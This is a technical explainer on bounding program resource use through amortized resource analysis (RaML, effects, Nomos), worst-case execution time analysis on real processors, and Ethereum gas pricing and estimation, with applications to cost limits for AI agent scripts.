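Most papers on AARA include a proof that their typing rules are sound. Under this theorem, the starting credit is at least the program's peak resource use, and the starting credit minus the ending credit is at least its net consumption. Both parts matter for memory, which a program can give back. A program that takes 10 cells and later returns 8 has a net consumption of 2, but it cannot run with fewer than 10. For money that a script cannot recover, peak use and net consumption are the same.

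Researchers also prove the theorem for unfinished runs, so even if a run fails or never ends, its consumption stays within the starting credit at every moment. If the bound counts every step of the program, the run must end, but a bound that counts only paid calls does not guarantee this.

The theorem rests on a cost semantics, a mathematical definition of the language that specifies what each step does and consumes. The proof does not fix the prices of the basic operations, so changing a price only requires solving the linear program again. If a summary rose from 1 cent to 1.5 cents, the condition p ≥ 1 + r would become p ≥ 1.5 + r, and the bound for both passes would rise from 3n to 3.5n cents. Someone still has to check by other means that the prices match reality. For the Renesas M32C/85, an embedded processor, researchers took the time for each block of machine code from a separate low-level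 analysis. The combined bound on running time was less than 34% above the worst time they measured.

A finished set of types is also a certificate, like those CrossCheck produces for loops, because a checker only has to confirm that the numbers satisfy the rules. The Mobile Resource Guarantees project (2002–2005) used this for code sent between machines. Its compiler included the annotated types in the compiled code, so the recipient could check the bound before running the program.

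### Resource Aware ML

Resource Aware ML (RaML), the main tool built on the method, analyses OCaml programs. Hoffmann, Das and Weng connected it to the standard OCaml compiler in *Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml* (2016), so it reuses the compiler's parser and type inference. The user chooses a cost model and the highest power allowed in the bound. RaML then generates the inequalities, passes them to a standard solver, and prints a formula for each function or a message that it found none.

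In their tests, Hoffmann and colleagues applied RaML to 411 functions with 6,018 lines of code in total. They took the code from OCaml libraries, a tutorial, programs they had written themselves, and CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. With evaluation steps as the cost, the results were as follows:

| Code | Functions | Bound found | Growth rate tight | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
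| Libraries, tutorial and own programs | 243 | 239 | 225 | 72 seconds |
| CompCert | 164 | 138 | 137 | 1,301 seconds |

RaML bounded 47 of the 51 functions in OCaml's standard list library in 3.2 seconds. The other four use a version of merge sort that halves a number with an operation RaML doesn't support. In CompCert, RaML found a linear bound for one list-reversal function and a quadratic bound for another, so a developer who read the bounds would know which one to avoid.

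One case study comes close to the spending limits that an agent's owner wants. Amazon charges DynamoDB database users by the number of queries they send, and RaML bounded how many queries an OCaml program would issue. But Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that program with RaML's restrictions in mind. The tool did not support modules, records, strings or objects, among other features, and they concede that this made it hard to apply directly to existing code. They could not process the files deeper in CompCert because those relied heavily on modules. The success rates above therefore describe code that RaML could process.

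The function `map` applies another function to every element of a list. RaML gives it a bound of 11n + 3 steps for a list of n elements, which leaves out the steps taken by the other function. If a script maps a paid model call over 200 documents, the bound includes those calls only when the user analyses `map` together with the function it applies.

The bounds can also be loose when a program runs two functions on the same data. Suppose one function takes many steps only on lists with many urgent tickets, and another only on lists with few. No list is the worst case for both, but RaML adds the two worst cases.

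### Numbers, and data that changes

The analysis attaches credit to pieces of data, such as the elements of a list, but a loop that counts up to a number has no such pieces. So in some of their benchmarks, Chu and colleagues represent a number n as a chain of n links, each of which can carry credit. This suits small counters but is an unnatural way to write most programs.

Quentin Carbonneaux and colleagues instead attached credit to the distance between two numbers. Take this loop, which costs 2 units per pass:

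```c
while (x < y) { x = x + 1; tick(2); }
```

Let the credit be 2 × max(y − x, 0). Adding 1 to x shortens the distance from x to y by 1 and frees 2 units, which cover the tick. The remaining credit is again twice the distance, so the same argument applies to the next pass. If x starts at 10 and y is 50, the loop uses at most 80 units. The credit serves as both a ranking function and a formula for resource use, and a solver can still find its coefficients.

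Data that a program changes in place is harder to analyse. RaML accepts mutable variables and arrays, but their contents cannot hold credit, because another part of the program could replace them. The Python queue at the start of this section keeps its credit in a list that it changes in place. To analyse the queue with RaML, a programmer would have to rewrite it so that each operation returns a new pair of lists.

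Circular references in object-oriented programs make this analysis harder. In a doubly linked list, every element points to both its neighbours, so a program can reach the same element by infinitely many paths. AARA counts credit separately for each path, and the total would be infinite. In 2006, Hofmann and Jost proposed shrinking the credit along longer paths until none remains. This requires solving inequalities between infinite trees of numbers, a problem that looked intractable in general. Bauer, Jost and Hofmann showed in 2018 that the inequalities this analysis produces are decidable. A decision procedure is still far from a tool for everyday code. RaML works on OCaml and the tool by Chu and colleagues on Standard ML, another functional language, but agents often write their scripts in Python.

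### Costs that double, and costs that halve

Some programs have no polynomial bound, and others have one that polynomial credit cannot establish. Kahn and Hoffmann start from a function that decides whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For each number, it calls itself once with the number included and once without, so in the worst case it performs 3·2ⁿ − 2 operations for n numbers. A larger program that calls this function only on lists whose length grows with the logarithm of the input can still have a polynomial bound, but AARA with polynomial credit cannot derive it, because no polynomial bounds the function itself.

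Their solution is a new family of credit functions, of which the simplest is p·(2ⁿ − 1). For a list with n + 1 elements we can split it as follows:

p·(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) = p + 2p·(2ⁿ − 1).

Taking off the first element frees p units and leaves a list with twice the annotation, enough for two recursive calls that each need p. The rule is linear, so the same kind of solver works. For the function above, the solution is p = 3 with 1 extra unit at the start. After a match, 3 + 1 = 4 units are available. The subtraction and the final "or" use 1 unit each, and each of the two recursive calls needs 1 unit to start. The total for n numbers is 1 + 3·(2ⁿ − 1) = 3·2ⁿ − 2, which is exact. For twenty numbers, the bound is 3,145,726 operations, a strong reason to reject the program or shorten the list.

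Logarithmic costs, which arise when a program halves its data at each step, are harder to analyze. If a list of n elements carries log n units of credit, removing one element frees log n − log(n − 1) units, and the analysis has no simple way to assign this small remainder to the rest of the list. Martin Hofmann and Georg Moser proposed credit of the form log(a·n + b). When one element is removed, b becomes a + b and the value stays the same, so no credit is lost. But finding a and b requires non-linear constraints, and it isn't clear how to limit the search to a finite set of functions. Chu and colleagues state that their tool cannot derive logarithmic bounds, so for a sorting routine that needs about n·log n steps, the best it can derive is a looser polynomial bound.

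### Trees of any shape

Programs often receive data that isn't a list or a simple binary tree, such as a discussion thread, where every comment and reply can have any number of replies. Grosen, Kahn and Hoffmann (2023), in *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types*, compare two functions. The first selects certain entries from a list and sorts them with quicksort. RaML finds its exact worst case, n² + n new list cells, where n counts only the selected entries. The second does the same for a tree with any number of branches at each node, and no existing AARA system could bound it. The problem had been open since AARA gained polynomial bounds in 2010.

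The difficulty was finding credit functions for such trees that still follow linear rules when a program takes the data apart. For lists, C(n,2) counts the ways to choose two elements in order. Grosen and colleagues generalised this by counting the ways a small pattern fits into a larger piece of data. A pattern for a tree is itself a small tree, so the count reflects the shape of the data, which earlier versions lost by flattening every tree into a list. The researchers proved that these functions work for data types that refer to themselves in any regular way, and that the resulting type system is sound.

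### Exceptions and effects

Many programs that call outside services handle failures with exceptions. When a step fails, the program abandons what it was doing and jumps to a handler, which may be in a different function. Earlier AARA systems let a program raise an exception, since stopping early can only lower resource use, but did not let it catch one. A handler uses resources of its own, and in April 2026 Chu and colleagues published the first version of AARA that can account for them.

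Their example computes the distance from each of n vectors to one point, using the function that steps through two lists of coordinates together. Each call costs 1 unit plus 1 unit per coordinate visited. If the point has too few coordinates, the function raises an exception, and the handler costs 1 more unit. Adding the handler's cost to every call gives 2n units plus the total length of the vectors, or 1,200 units for 100 vectors with 10 coordinates each.

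The new analysis gives 1,100. It attaches 1 unit of credit to the exception, so the code that raises it must supply the unit and the handler can use it. The unit is always available in this program because the exception occurs only when the point runs out of coordinates first, which leaves at least one coordinate of the vector unvisited and its credit unused.

The same idea extends to effects. An effect is an operation that a program requests by name, such as "store this list", and that a handler elsewhere carries out before the program continues. Tool calls in an agent script are similar, because the script requests an action and other software decides how to perform it. The analysis gives each effect a type that specifies how much credit must accompany the request and how much comes back with the answer.

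In one example, a program stores n lists, takes them all out again and reads every element. Storing a list, taking one out and reading an element each use 1 unit, as does a final attempt to take out a list when the store is empty. Each request to store a list comes with 2 units plus 1 per element. The handler uses 1 unit and keeps the rest with the list, and the program gets those units back when it takes the list out. The bound is 1 + 2n plus the total number of elements. For two lists of 3 and 5 elements, it is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 units.

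Chu and colleagues tested their tool, RaML+, on 21 small programs they wrote themselves. RaML could analyse six of them. The other 15 catch exceptions or use effects, which no earlier technique could handle. RaML+ bounded all but one of the 21, with exact constant factors, and was faster than RaML on the six that both could analyse. The tests show that the rules work on the patterns they were designed for, but not how often the tool would succeed on other people's programs.

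### Putting a cost into an interface

An effect type gives the requesting code an operation's resource use without showing how the handler works. Nomos, a language for smart contracts by Ankush Das and colleagues, applies the same principle to programs that exchange messages. It adds amounts of credit to session types, which describe the order and content of the messages that two parties may send. The sender of a message then hands over enough credit for the work the message causes at the other end. Hoffmann and Jost explain that this is useful for contracts because users commonly have to pay in advance for the computation they trigger, without knowing what the contract has stored.

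Suppose an auction contract uses 5 units to record a bid and 3 units to refund it later if it loses. The interface can require 8 units with every bid. The contract uses 5 immediately and stores the other 3 with the bid, as the queue did with its items. When the auction closes after 101 bids, the 100 refunds use 300 units, which the losing bidders have already supplied. Without the stored credit, whoever closed the auction would have to supply 3 units for every losing bid.

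The contract and the programs that use it can also be checked separately. The analyser checks the contract's code against the stated amounts once, and then needs only the interface to bound a program that uses the contract. If the contract's author later changes the code so that recording a bid uses 7 units, the check against the old interface fails.

An interface can state a cost only in terms of what the caller can see. The one program that RaML+ failed to bound was a queue built from a single list, which Chu and colleagues had included on purpose. In this queue, either adding or removing an item requires going through the whole list, so the cost of a request depends on the handler's private data, and no type for the request can express it. When they replaced it with a two-list queue, whose operations each have constant amortized cost, RaML+ found a tight bound.

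## How is worst-case execution time bounded on a real processor?

Cost equations and amortized types both require a fixed amount of resource use for each basic operation. But an instruction has no fixed execution time on a modern processor, because the time it takes depends on what the processor did before it. Worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on a given processor. WCET analysis models the processor as well as the program and produces an upper bound on that time, usually a single number of clock cycles.

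### Who needs such bounds

Engineers need WCET bounds for hard real-time systems, in which a late result counts as a failure. Suppose one processor in a car must run three control tasks every 10 milliseconds, and their bounds are 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds. The total is at most 9 milliseconds, so every task finishes in time. If a looser analysis gave bounds of 4, 6 and 8 milliseconds, the total would be 18, and the manufacturer might buy a faster processor it doesn't need. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a software verifier of that name, warns of this waste of processor capacity. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the aeronautics and automotive industries were already using WCET tools routinely.

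In *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the evidence it will accept for aircraft computers with several processor cores. The applicant must show that each program has enough time to finish while all the other software on the processor is running. The guidance applies to the three strictest of five levels of development rigour. An applicant may use a different method if it is equally safe and EASA approves it. The American counterpart is the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-193* (2024).

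### Why one instruction has many possible times

On simple 8-bit and 16-bit processors, each instruction takes a roughly fixed time, so early analysts looked up the times in the processor's manual and added them. If one piece of code takes at most 30 cycles and the next at most 50, together they take at most 80.

Caches, pipelines and branch prediction make this sum unreliable. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data and instructions. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems*, model a processor with two levels of cache, where a read takes 1 cycle from the first level, 5 from the second and 100 if it misses both. A pipeline works on several instructions at once in overlapping stages, so an instruction may have to wait for an earlier one. With branch prediction, the processor guesses which way a branch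 will go and starts work on that side early, then discards the work if the guess was wrong.

Assuming the worst case for every instruction often gives a total that is far too high. Suppose the first pass of a loop takes 20 cycles because its code is not yet in the cache, and each of the other 99 passes takes 10. The loop takes 1,010 cycles, but assuming 20 cycles for every pass gives 2,000. Analysers avoid this by keeping separate bounds for separate contexts, such as the first pass and all later ones.

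### From the binary to a time for each block

aiT, a commercial tool from the German company AbsInt, divides the work into stages, which *Verifying Safety-Critical Timing and Memory-Usage Properties of Embedded Software by Abstract Interpretation* (2007) describes in order. aiT starts from the compiled program, because the source code does not show which registers and memory addresses the program will use. It decodes the machine instructions and rebuilds the control-flow graph. Jumps whose target the program computes as it runs, such as calls through function pointers, are difficult at this stage. If aiT can't find the possible targets, the user has to supply them.

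Value analysis then computes the range of values each register can hold at every point in the program. These ranges show which memory addresses an instruction can access and which branches no run can take. They also help bound loops. *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023) gives the example of a loop that repeats while x is less than 5, where x is a whole number that starts at 0 or above. The loop's test runs at most six times, which happens when x starts at 0. More complicated loops need the ranking functions described earlier or an annotation from the programmer. Wilhelm and colleagues report that most of the difficulties in industrial case studies came from loop bounds and similar annotations.

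The cache stage uses abstract interpretation, a technique that runs the program on descriptions of many possible states at once. Suppose a cache has room for two blocks and always replaces the block that has been unused for longest. The program loads block A, then block B, and reaches a branch. One side uses A again, and the other loads a new block, C.

| After the branch | Most recently used | Least recently used |
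|---|---|---|
| Side that uses A | A | B |
| Side that loads C | C | B |

When the two sides of the branch meet again, the analyser doesn't know which one the program took, so it keeps two summaries. The "must" summary lists blocks that are in the cache on every path, here only B. The "may" summary lists blocks that are in the cache on at least one path, here A, B and C. If the next instruction reads B, the read is a sure hit, and if it reads a fourth block, D, the read is a sure miss. A read of A could be either, so the analyser leaves it unclassified. *WCET analysis of multi-level set-associative instruction caches* (2008) counts every unclassified read as a miss in its experiments.

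A third summary, called persistence, identifies blocks that may be missing from the cache at first but stay there once a loop has loaded them. With the 1-cycle and 100-cycle times above, ten reads of such a block take at most 100 + 9 = 109 cycles. Without persistence, the analyser might have to allow 1,000 cycles.

The quality of these summaries depends on how the cache chooses which block to replace. Wilhelm and colleagues report that cache contents are harder to predict on the ColdFire 5307 and the PowerPC 750 and 755, because these processors do not strictly replace the least recently used block.

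Pipeline analysis follows the instructions of each block through a model of the processor, using the results of cache analysis, and gives an upper bound in cycles on the block's execution time in each context.

### Finding the longest path

The last stage combines the block times into a bound for the whole program. Suppose a program has an entry block that takes 10 cycles, a loop header that takes 4, and an exit block that takes 5. The loop makes at most 10 passes, and after the header, each pass takes either a 20-cycle branch or an 8-cycle branch.

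The analyser could list every path and add up its cycles. With two choices on each pass, there are 1,024 paths of exactly ten passes, and with 100 passes there would be more than 10³⁰. Yau-Tsun Li and Sharad Malik proposed a way round this in 1995, implicit path enumeration. The analyser asks only how often each block runs, and lets a solver find the counts that give the largest total:

```
maximise    10*entry + 4*header + 20*slow + 8*fast + 5*exit

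subject to  entry = 1
            exit = 1
            header = entry + slow + fast      (ways into the header)
            header = slow + fast + exit       (ways out of the header)
            slow + fast <= 10                 (loop bound)
```

Each name stands for the number of times that block runs. The third and fourth constraints require the program to enter a block as often as it leaves it. The header runs 11 times when the loop makes 10 passes, because the program tests the condition once more before leaving. Each block must run a whole number of times, so this is an integer linear programming problem.

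With these constraints, the solver chooses the slow branch on every pass. Suppose we also know that the slow branch can occur only once, perhaps because it sets up a table that later passes reuse. We add one constraint, slow ≤ 1, and the bound drops from 259 to 151 cycles:

| Block | Cycles per run | Runs | Total | Runs if slow ≤ 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
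| Header | 4 | 11 | 44 | 11 | 44 |
| Slow branch | 20 | 10 | 200 | 1 | 20 |
| Fast branch | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 72 |
| Exit | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| **Bound** | | | **259** | | **151** |

An older method multiplies the time of the slowest pass by the loop bound, as many of the loop analysers described earlier do. It also gives 259 here, but Wilhelm and colleagues explain that it generally cannot use an extra fact such as slow ≤ 1. Such facts are easy to add to the linear program, but the resulting problem can be very slow to solve. A heuristic that returned a good but not optimal solution would be unsafe, because the true worst case might be higher.

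*EnergyAnalyzer* (2023), which applies WCET techniques to energy instead of time on a small ARM processor, shows how much an estimate can be affected by missing facts about which paths a program can take. For 43 benchmarks, the static result was within 1% of the same energy model's figure for a simulated run. For nsichneu, a program that imitates a state machine with many branches, the two differed by 109% because the analysis could not rule out combinations of branches that never occur together.

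### When a faster step makes the program slower

On some processors, counting an unclassified read as a miss can give a bound that is too low, even though a miss is slower than a hit. Reinhold Heckmann and colleagues found this problem on the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which fetches instructions from one side of a branch before it knows which side the program will take.

Suppose a miss takes 25 cycles and a hit takes 1. On a hit, the processor has time to start fetching instructions from the wrong side of the branch, and these push two useful blocks out of the cache. Reloading them takes 50 cycles, for a total of 51. On a miss, the processor is still waiting for the first instruction when the branch is resolved, so it never fetches the wrong ones, and the total is 25. An analyser that considered only the miss would report 25 cycles for code that can take 51.

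Researchers call this a timing anomaly. Ronald Graham described a related scheduling effect in 1966, in which finishing one job early changes the order of the later jobs and delays the last one. The same thing can happen inside a processor when instructions compete for its units.

On a processor with anomalies, the analyser may have to follow both the hit and the miss. Twenty such choices in a row can produce about a million (2²⁰) combinations unless the analyser can merge some of them. Anomalies also make testing harder, because testers may not know which state is the worst and so can't set the processor to it before a measurement. On simple processors without anomalies, the analyser can treat the cache and the pipeline separately, which makes the model much easier to build.

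### Other programs on the same chip

Most tools in the survey by Wilhelm and colleagues analysed one program running without interruption on a single-core processor. On a multicore processor, programs on different cores compete for shared caches, memory and the connections between them. EASA warns that this interference can make software take much longer than it does when it runs alone.

A simple analysis assumes that the other cores interfere as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues reduced this pessimism in 2022 by using the order in which each program reaches its loops and other regions. If a region of one program suffers interference from a region of a second program, the first program's later regions can't suffer interference from the second program's earlier ones. But their method still counted every access to a block as a miss if the competing region accessed the same part of the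 cache even once.

Zhao and colleagues count the shared-cache accesses made by programs on different cores and track how close each block is to replacement. Suppose a program reads one block 50 times while a program on another core makes a single access that could displace it. That access can cause at most one extra miss for this block. A miss takes 100 cycles instead of 5, so the interference is at most 95 cycles, whereas the older method would allow 50 × 95 = 4,750.

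Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on 36 tasks from the TACLeBench collection, each paired in turn with 12 interfering tasks. They modelled a dual-core processor that executes instructions in order, with 512 bytes of private cache per core and a small shared cache. The new method cut the estimated interference by 52.31% on average, and the total WCET estimate by 8.94%. For the 26 tasks that could lose blocks from the shared cache, the reductions were 72.43% and 12.38%. Both methods gave the same bounds for the other ten. The new method took longer to analyse some tasks (8,503 seconds instead of 1,738 in one case) and far less time to analyse others.

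These percentages compare one bound with another, not with measured times, so they show that the new bounds are tighter but not how close they are to the real worst case. The modelled caches are also much smaller than those in a server processor.

In *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures*, Pedroni (2026) proves a simple formula for a simpler processor. If N cores share a cache and each miss takes L cycles, the other cores can delay each critical memory access by at most (N − 1) × L cycles. With four cores, 100-cycle misses and 1,000 critical accesses, the total delay is at most 3 × 100 × 1,000 = 300,000 cycles. The formula requires that each memory block has only one possible place in the shared cache, that the cache handles one miss at a time, that every task stays on its own core, and that there is no power management during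 the analysed period. These conditions rule out most general-purpose chips. Pedroni, the founder of a processor company, reports no measurements.

Aviation guidance allows two ways to handle interference between programs. If the platform strictly separates programs in time and in their use of shared resources, the applicant can find the WCET of each program separately. Otherwise the applicant must identify the channels through which programs can delay each other and verify the measures taken against this interference. Where interference remains, EASA wants the WCET determined by analysis and confirmed by a test on the actual processor, with all the software running in its final configuration. It considers simulation less representative than this test because the mechanisms inside the chip are proprietary.

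### Measuring instead of modelling

Measuring running time on the real chip doesn't require a model of the processor. A static analyser is only as good as its model, and Wilhelm and colleagues observe that manufacturers generally publish too little to build and validate one. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with measurements, which can reveal errors but can't prove that there are none. Measurement also shows how much the running time varies between ordinary runs, which a single worst-case number doesn't show.

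Like profiling, however, measurement covers only what the tester tried, which here includes processor states as well as inputs. Hybrid tools reduce this problem by timing short stretches of code and then using path analysis to combine the times. *Importance of Worst-Case Execution Time*, a page by the vendor Rapita Systems, argues that this gives results that are neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The combined result covers paths that no test followed from start to finish, but it can still be too high or too low, and the tool can't determine which. Suppose the longest observed times of two stretches are 30 and 50 cycles, which the tool adds to get 80. That total is too high if one stretch is slow only when the other is fast. It is too low if the second stretch can take 70 cycles in a state that no test reached, since the real total could then be 100.

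Probabilistic analysis estimates how often a program will exceed a given time instead of setting an absolute limit. One approach uses extreme value theory to fit a statistical curve to the longest measured times. Suppose the curve predicts that one run in a billion will exceed a certain time. A task that runs 100 times a second makes 360,000 runs an hour, so it would exceed that time about once every 2,800 hours. That would be negligible for a video player, but engineers building a flight control system would have to weigh it against the required failure rate.

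The figure is valid only if the measured runs resemble future ones and the curve fits well beyond the longest measured run. Methods based on inequalities, such as the one in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation* (2025), need weaker assumptions. For example, by Markov's inequality, a program that takes 10 milliseconds on average can take a second or longer in at most one run in 100. This bound holds for any distribution of times, but it is usually very loose, and testers still have to estimate the average from their measurements.

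Static bounds suit systems that need a guarantee and run on a processor engineers can model. Measurement suits systems that can tolerate an occasional late result, or processors too complex to model reliably. In practice engineers use both, as in the aviation guidance, where a test confirms the analysis.

### How close the bounds come to observed times

The survey by Wilhelm and colleagues compares three studies of overestimation. The bounds did not become steadily tighter, although the methods improved, because the cost of a cache miss grew at the same time:

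| Year | Cycles per cache miss | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 20–30% |
| 2002 | 25 | 15% |
| 2005 | 60 to 200 | 30–50% |

For industrial programs on processors without a cache, the bounds were mostly 5–15% above measured times, though the case studies often needed many manual annotations and detailed knowledge of the code. *Execution Time Analysis for Industrial Control Applications* (2014) reports a similar error, below 10% on simple processors, but only when the path the analyser predicts roughly matches the path the program follows in the test. These percentages are measured against the longest observed time, which may be below the true worst case, so the bounds may be closer to the worst case than they appear.

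*LLTA* (2026) tests a recent open-source analyser on two small microcontrollers, an MSP430 and an ESP32. The researchers ran each program from the Mälardalen benchmark suite five times on the device and compared the longest run with the bound for the same binary. Every bound that the tool reported as sound was at least as high as the measured time. On the MSP430, the tool flagged eight bounds as unsound because the programs call library routines that it couldn't analyse, and the measured times exceeded five of those bounds. Each program had only one input, so the test could expose a bad bound but couldn't show that the others hold for every input.

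### What carries over to a cloud sandbox

An AI agent's script often runs in a cloud sandbox, an isolated environment on a provider's computer. The path step described above could work there, because it can use any quantity assigned to each block. *EnergyAnalyzer* used energy instead of cycles, and money would work equally well. The stages that find a time for each block seem poorly suited to a sandbox, given the conditions that WCET tools need.

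Agents often write Python scripts. To run one, the processor executes an interpreter, which reads the script as data. Wilhelm and colleagues mention one successful analysis of an interpreter together with the code it interprets, on a complex processor, and it took about a day. Each new script would need a new analysis, which makes little sense for a script that an agent just wrote and will run once. Python's interpreter also constantly allocates memory and calls many functions through pointers, and both easily ruin the precision of an analysis.

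The hardware is usually unknown as well. An aircraft manufacturer must tell EASA the exact processor model, the number of active cores and any features that change the clock speed. A sandbox customer may know none of these, and the provider can move the next run to a different machine. Without the clock speed, even a proved bound in cycles can't be converted to seconds, since a million cycles take 0.33 milliseconds at 3 GHz and 0.5 milliseconds at 2 GHz.

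Other customers' programs may share the processor, and the script's owner can't list them or control when they run. Provider software can also move work between cores, but the European guidance assumes that programs stay on the cores they start on. The guidance also doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one core on many server processors.

Network waits are a larger problem for most agent scripts. When a script calls a language model, the local processor may be almost idle for several seconds while the script waits for a remote server. The wait depends on the length of the answer, the load on the service and the state of the network, none of which are covered by a model of the local processor.

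The owner can still limit the waiting time by setting a time limit on each call. The ticket script from the first section makes at most 200 model calls and 600 attempts to send a text message. With limits of 60 seconds per model call and 10 seconds per text attempt, the script waits at most 200 × 60 + 600 × 10 = 18,000 seconds, or five hours, for these calls. If a model call normally takes 3 seconds, a quiet run takes about ten minutes. The five-hour limit assumes that calls are not silently retried and that each time limit covers the whole call. In some network libraries, the limit applies only to the wait for the next piece of data, so a slow response can last much longer.

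Wall-clock time, the elapsed time including waiting, therefore usually needs a timeout that caps the length of the whole run. A timeout works for any program on any machine because it requires no knowledge of either.

Like the cap on dyade in the first section, a timeout can leave the owner with a bill and an unfinished job, and it gives no warning before the run. Suppose the timeout is 15 minutes and each model call takes 5 seconds that day. The 200 calls need 1,000 seconds, but the script has only 900, so it stops with 20 tickets unread. If the script kept no record of its progress, a second run would start from the first ticket.

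The timeout also does not distinguish a script that is stuck from one that needs another two minutes. A longer limit lets the slow script finish but lets the stuck one waste more time. A five-hour limit would fit the bound on waiting, but a script that hung in its first minute would occupy the sandbox for the rest of that time.

Wilhelm and colleagues describe a design for real-time systems, proposed by Aravindh Anantaraman and colleagues, that runs a task on a fast processor too complex to analyse and checks its progress at set points. If the task falls behind, the processor switches to a simple mode with a proved bound, early enough to meet the deadline. The ticket script could use similar checkpoints, for example to stop cleanly and save its results if it has used most of its time. But it has no mode with a proved bound to switch to, because nothing on its side can guarantee when the model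 service will answer.

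## How does Ethereum price, estimate and cap a computation?

Ethereum charges for each operation a computation performs, so the charge does not depend on the processor. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of accounts and programs, called smart contracts, that thousands of independent computers maintain together. These computers all run the same contracts and must reach the same result, so the charge can't be based on running time, which varies between them. A fixed list sets the price of each operation in gas, a unit of computational work. Whoever sends a transaction, which is a signed request to move money or run a contract, pays for the gas it uses.

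### How the meter works

Contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), an imaginary computer that every participant's software simulates. Cabral, Antonino and Sampaio (2025), in *Demystification and Near-perfect Estimation of Minimum Gas Limit and Gas Used*, work through four instructions, starting with 10,000 gas left. Two of them load a small number and use 3 gas each. A read from the contract's permanent storage uses 2,100, and an addition uses 3. Together they use 2,109 gas, leaving 7,891.

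The sender chooses a gas limit, the most gas the transaction may use. Before the run starts, the sender must have enough ether, Ethereum's currency, to pay for all of it. Ethereum first deducts a fixed 21,000 gas, plus a charge for any data the sender attaches. The EVM then deducts gas for each operation. If the remaining gas can't cover the next operation, the EVM stops the run and undoes every change the transaction has made. The sender still pays the fee, because the network has done the work.

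| What happens | Changes to stored data | Gas the sender pays for |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is below the initial charge | None, because the run never starts | None |
| The run finishes | Stay in place | What the run used |
| The contract itself cancels the run | Disappear | What the run used until then |
| The gas runs out | Disappear | The whole limit |

This cap lets the network accept contracts that nobody has analysed. A contract with an endless loop stops when its gas is gone, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether it halts. (Some other contract languages forbid unbounded loops instead.)

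The rollback also prevents half-finished work. In the first section, a cap of 10 ticks left dyade with two rows out of three. On Ethereum those two rows would disappear, although the fee for them would not be refunded. Ethereum can undo them because everything a contract changes is in the shared record, but a rollback could not unsend a text message that the ticket script had already sent.

### From gas to money

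Gas measures work, and the price of a unit of gas changes with demand. A sender therefore also sets a maximum fee per unit, usually in gwei (billionths of an ether). The sender pays in fees at most the gas limit times this maximum. With a limit of 100,000 gas and a maximum of 20 gwei, that is 0.002 ether. If the run uses 60,000 gas while the going price is 15 gwei, the fee is 0.0009 ether. If the going price rises above 20 gwei, the transaction waits.

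In dollars the ceiling still moves. At an exchange rate of $2,000 per ether, 0.002 ether is $4, and at $4,000 it is $8.

The ceiling also limits only the fee. A transaction can send ether to another account, and a contract can move other assets that the sender has allowed it to handle. The lottery contract described below pays out 98% of its balance in a single call capped at 400,000 gas.

Ethereum also caps the gas limit that any sender can set on a transaction. The network groups transactions into blocks, about one every 12 seconds, and each block has its own gas limit. A single transaction could previously fill a whole block. In *EIP-7825*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024) argued that such transactions load the network unevenly and make blocks slow to verify. They proposed rejecting any transaction with a gas limit above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), whatever the block's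 limit.

The rule took effect on 3 December 2025 as part of an upgrade described in Nixo and Havel's *Fusaka*. Software released for the same upgrade raised the default block limit to 60 million gas, enough for three transactions at the cap. *Capping Transaction Gas*, a study of 252 million transactions over six months, had found that the cap would affect mainly a small number of sophisticated users and would cost none of them more than 0.27 ether over that period.

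The cap applies to the gas limit the sender sets, so the network rejects a simple payment with a limit of 20 million gas, even though it needs only 21,000. The sender pays no fee because the transaction never enters a block. A job that needs more gas than the cap has to be split into several transactions, and a failure then rolls back only the transaction in which it occurs.

### Finding a gas limit by trial

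A sender who sets the gas limit too low still pays for the failed run. To help senders choose a limit, Ethereum clients, the programs computers use to join the network, offer the function `eth_estimateGas`. It runs the transaction on the client's own copy of the stored data, without sending it, and looks for the smallest gas limit at which the run succeeds.

Cabral and colleagues describe how Geth, a widely used client, estimates a transaction's gas limit with a binary search. Geth first runs the transaction with the highest limit it may consider, which depends on the block's gas limit and what the sender can afford. If the run succeeds, Geth tries a limit halfway between that one and the initial charge, then keeps halving the range that can still contain the answer.

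Suppose a transaction needs a limit of 65,000 gas, and the client searches from 21,000 to the cap of 16,777,216. It tries the cap first, then about 8.4 million, then 4.2 million, and so on. The trial at 86,452 succeeds, the one at 53,725 fails, and the one at 70,088 succeeds. The client finds 65,000 exactly in at most 25 trials.

The method assumes that if a run succeeds with some limit, it also succeeds with any higher one. A contract can break this assumption because it can read how much gas is left. Cabral and colleagues wrote a function that cancels the run if the remaining gas is between 30,000 and 20 million. The function succeeds with a limit of 21,275, but the search never tried a limit that low and returned 20,021,255. Transactions can no longer have a limit that high, so a search that started at today's cap would fail on its first trial and find nothing. Cabral and colleagues note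 that contracts typically don't behave like this.

### Why a run needs more gas than it uses

A transaction's minimum gas limit is the smallest limit with which it succeeds. Gas used is the amount the sender pays for after the run. The minimum gas limit is often higher than gas used, for several reasons, but Cabral and colleagues found researchers who had treated the two as the same.

Because of refunds, a transaction can need a higher gas limit than the amount of gas the sender pays for. Ethereum refunds some gas when a contract clears a stored value, but credits the refund only at the end of the run. Suppose a call consumes 26,000 gas and earns a refund of 4,800. The sender pays for 21,200 gas, but with a limit of 21,200 the call would run out before receiving the refund.

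Calls between contracts have a similar effect. When one contract calls another, it can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so that it keeps some to finish with. If the inner call needs 630,000 gas, the calling contract must have 640,000 when it makes the call, and it holds back 10,000. If it then needs only 2,000 to finish, 8,000 is left unspent, but the inner call would have failed with a gas limit 8,000 lower.

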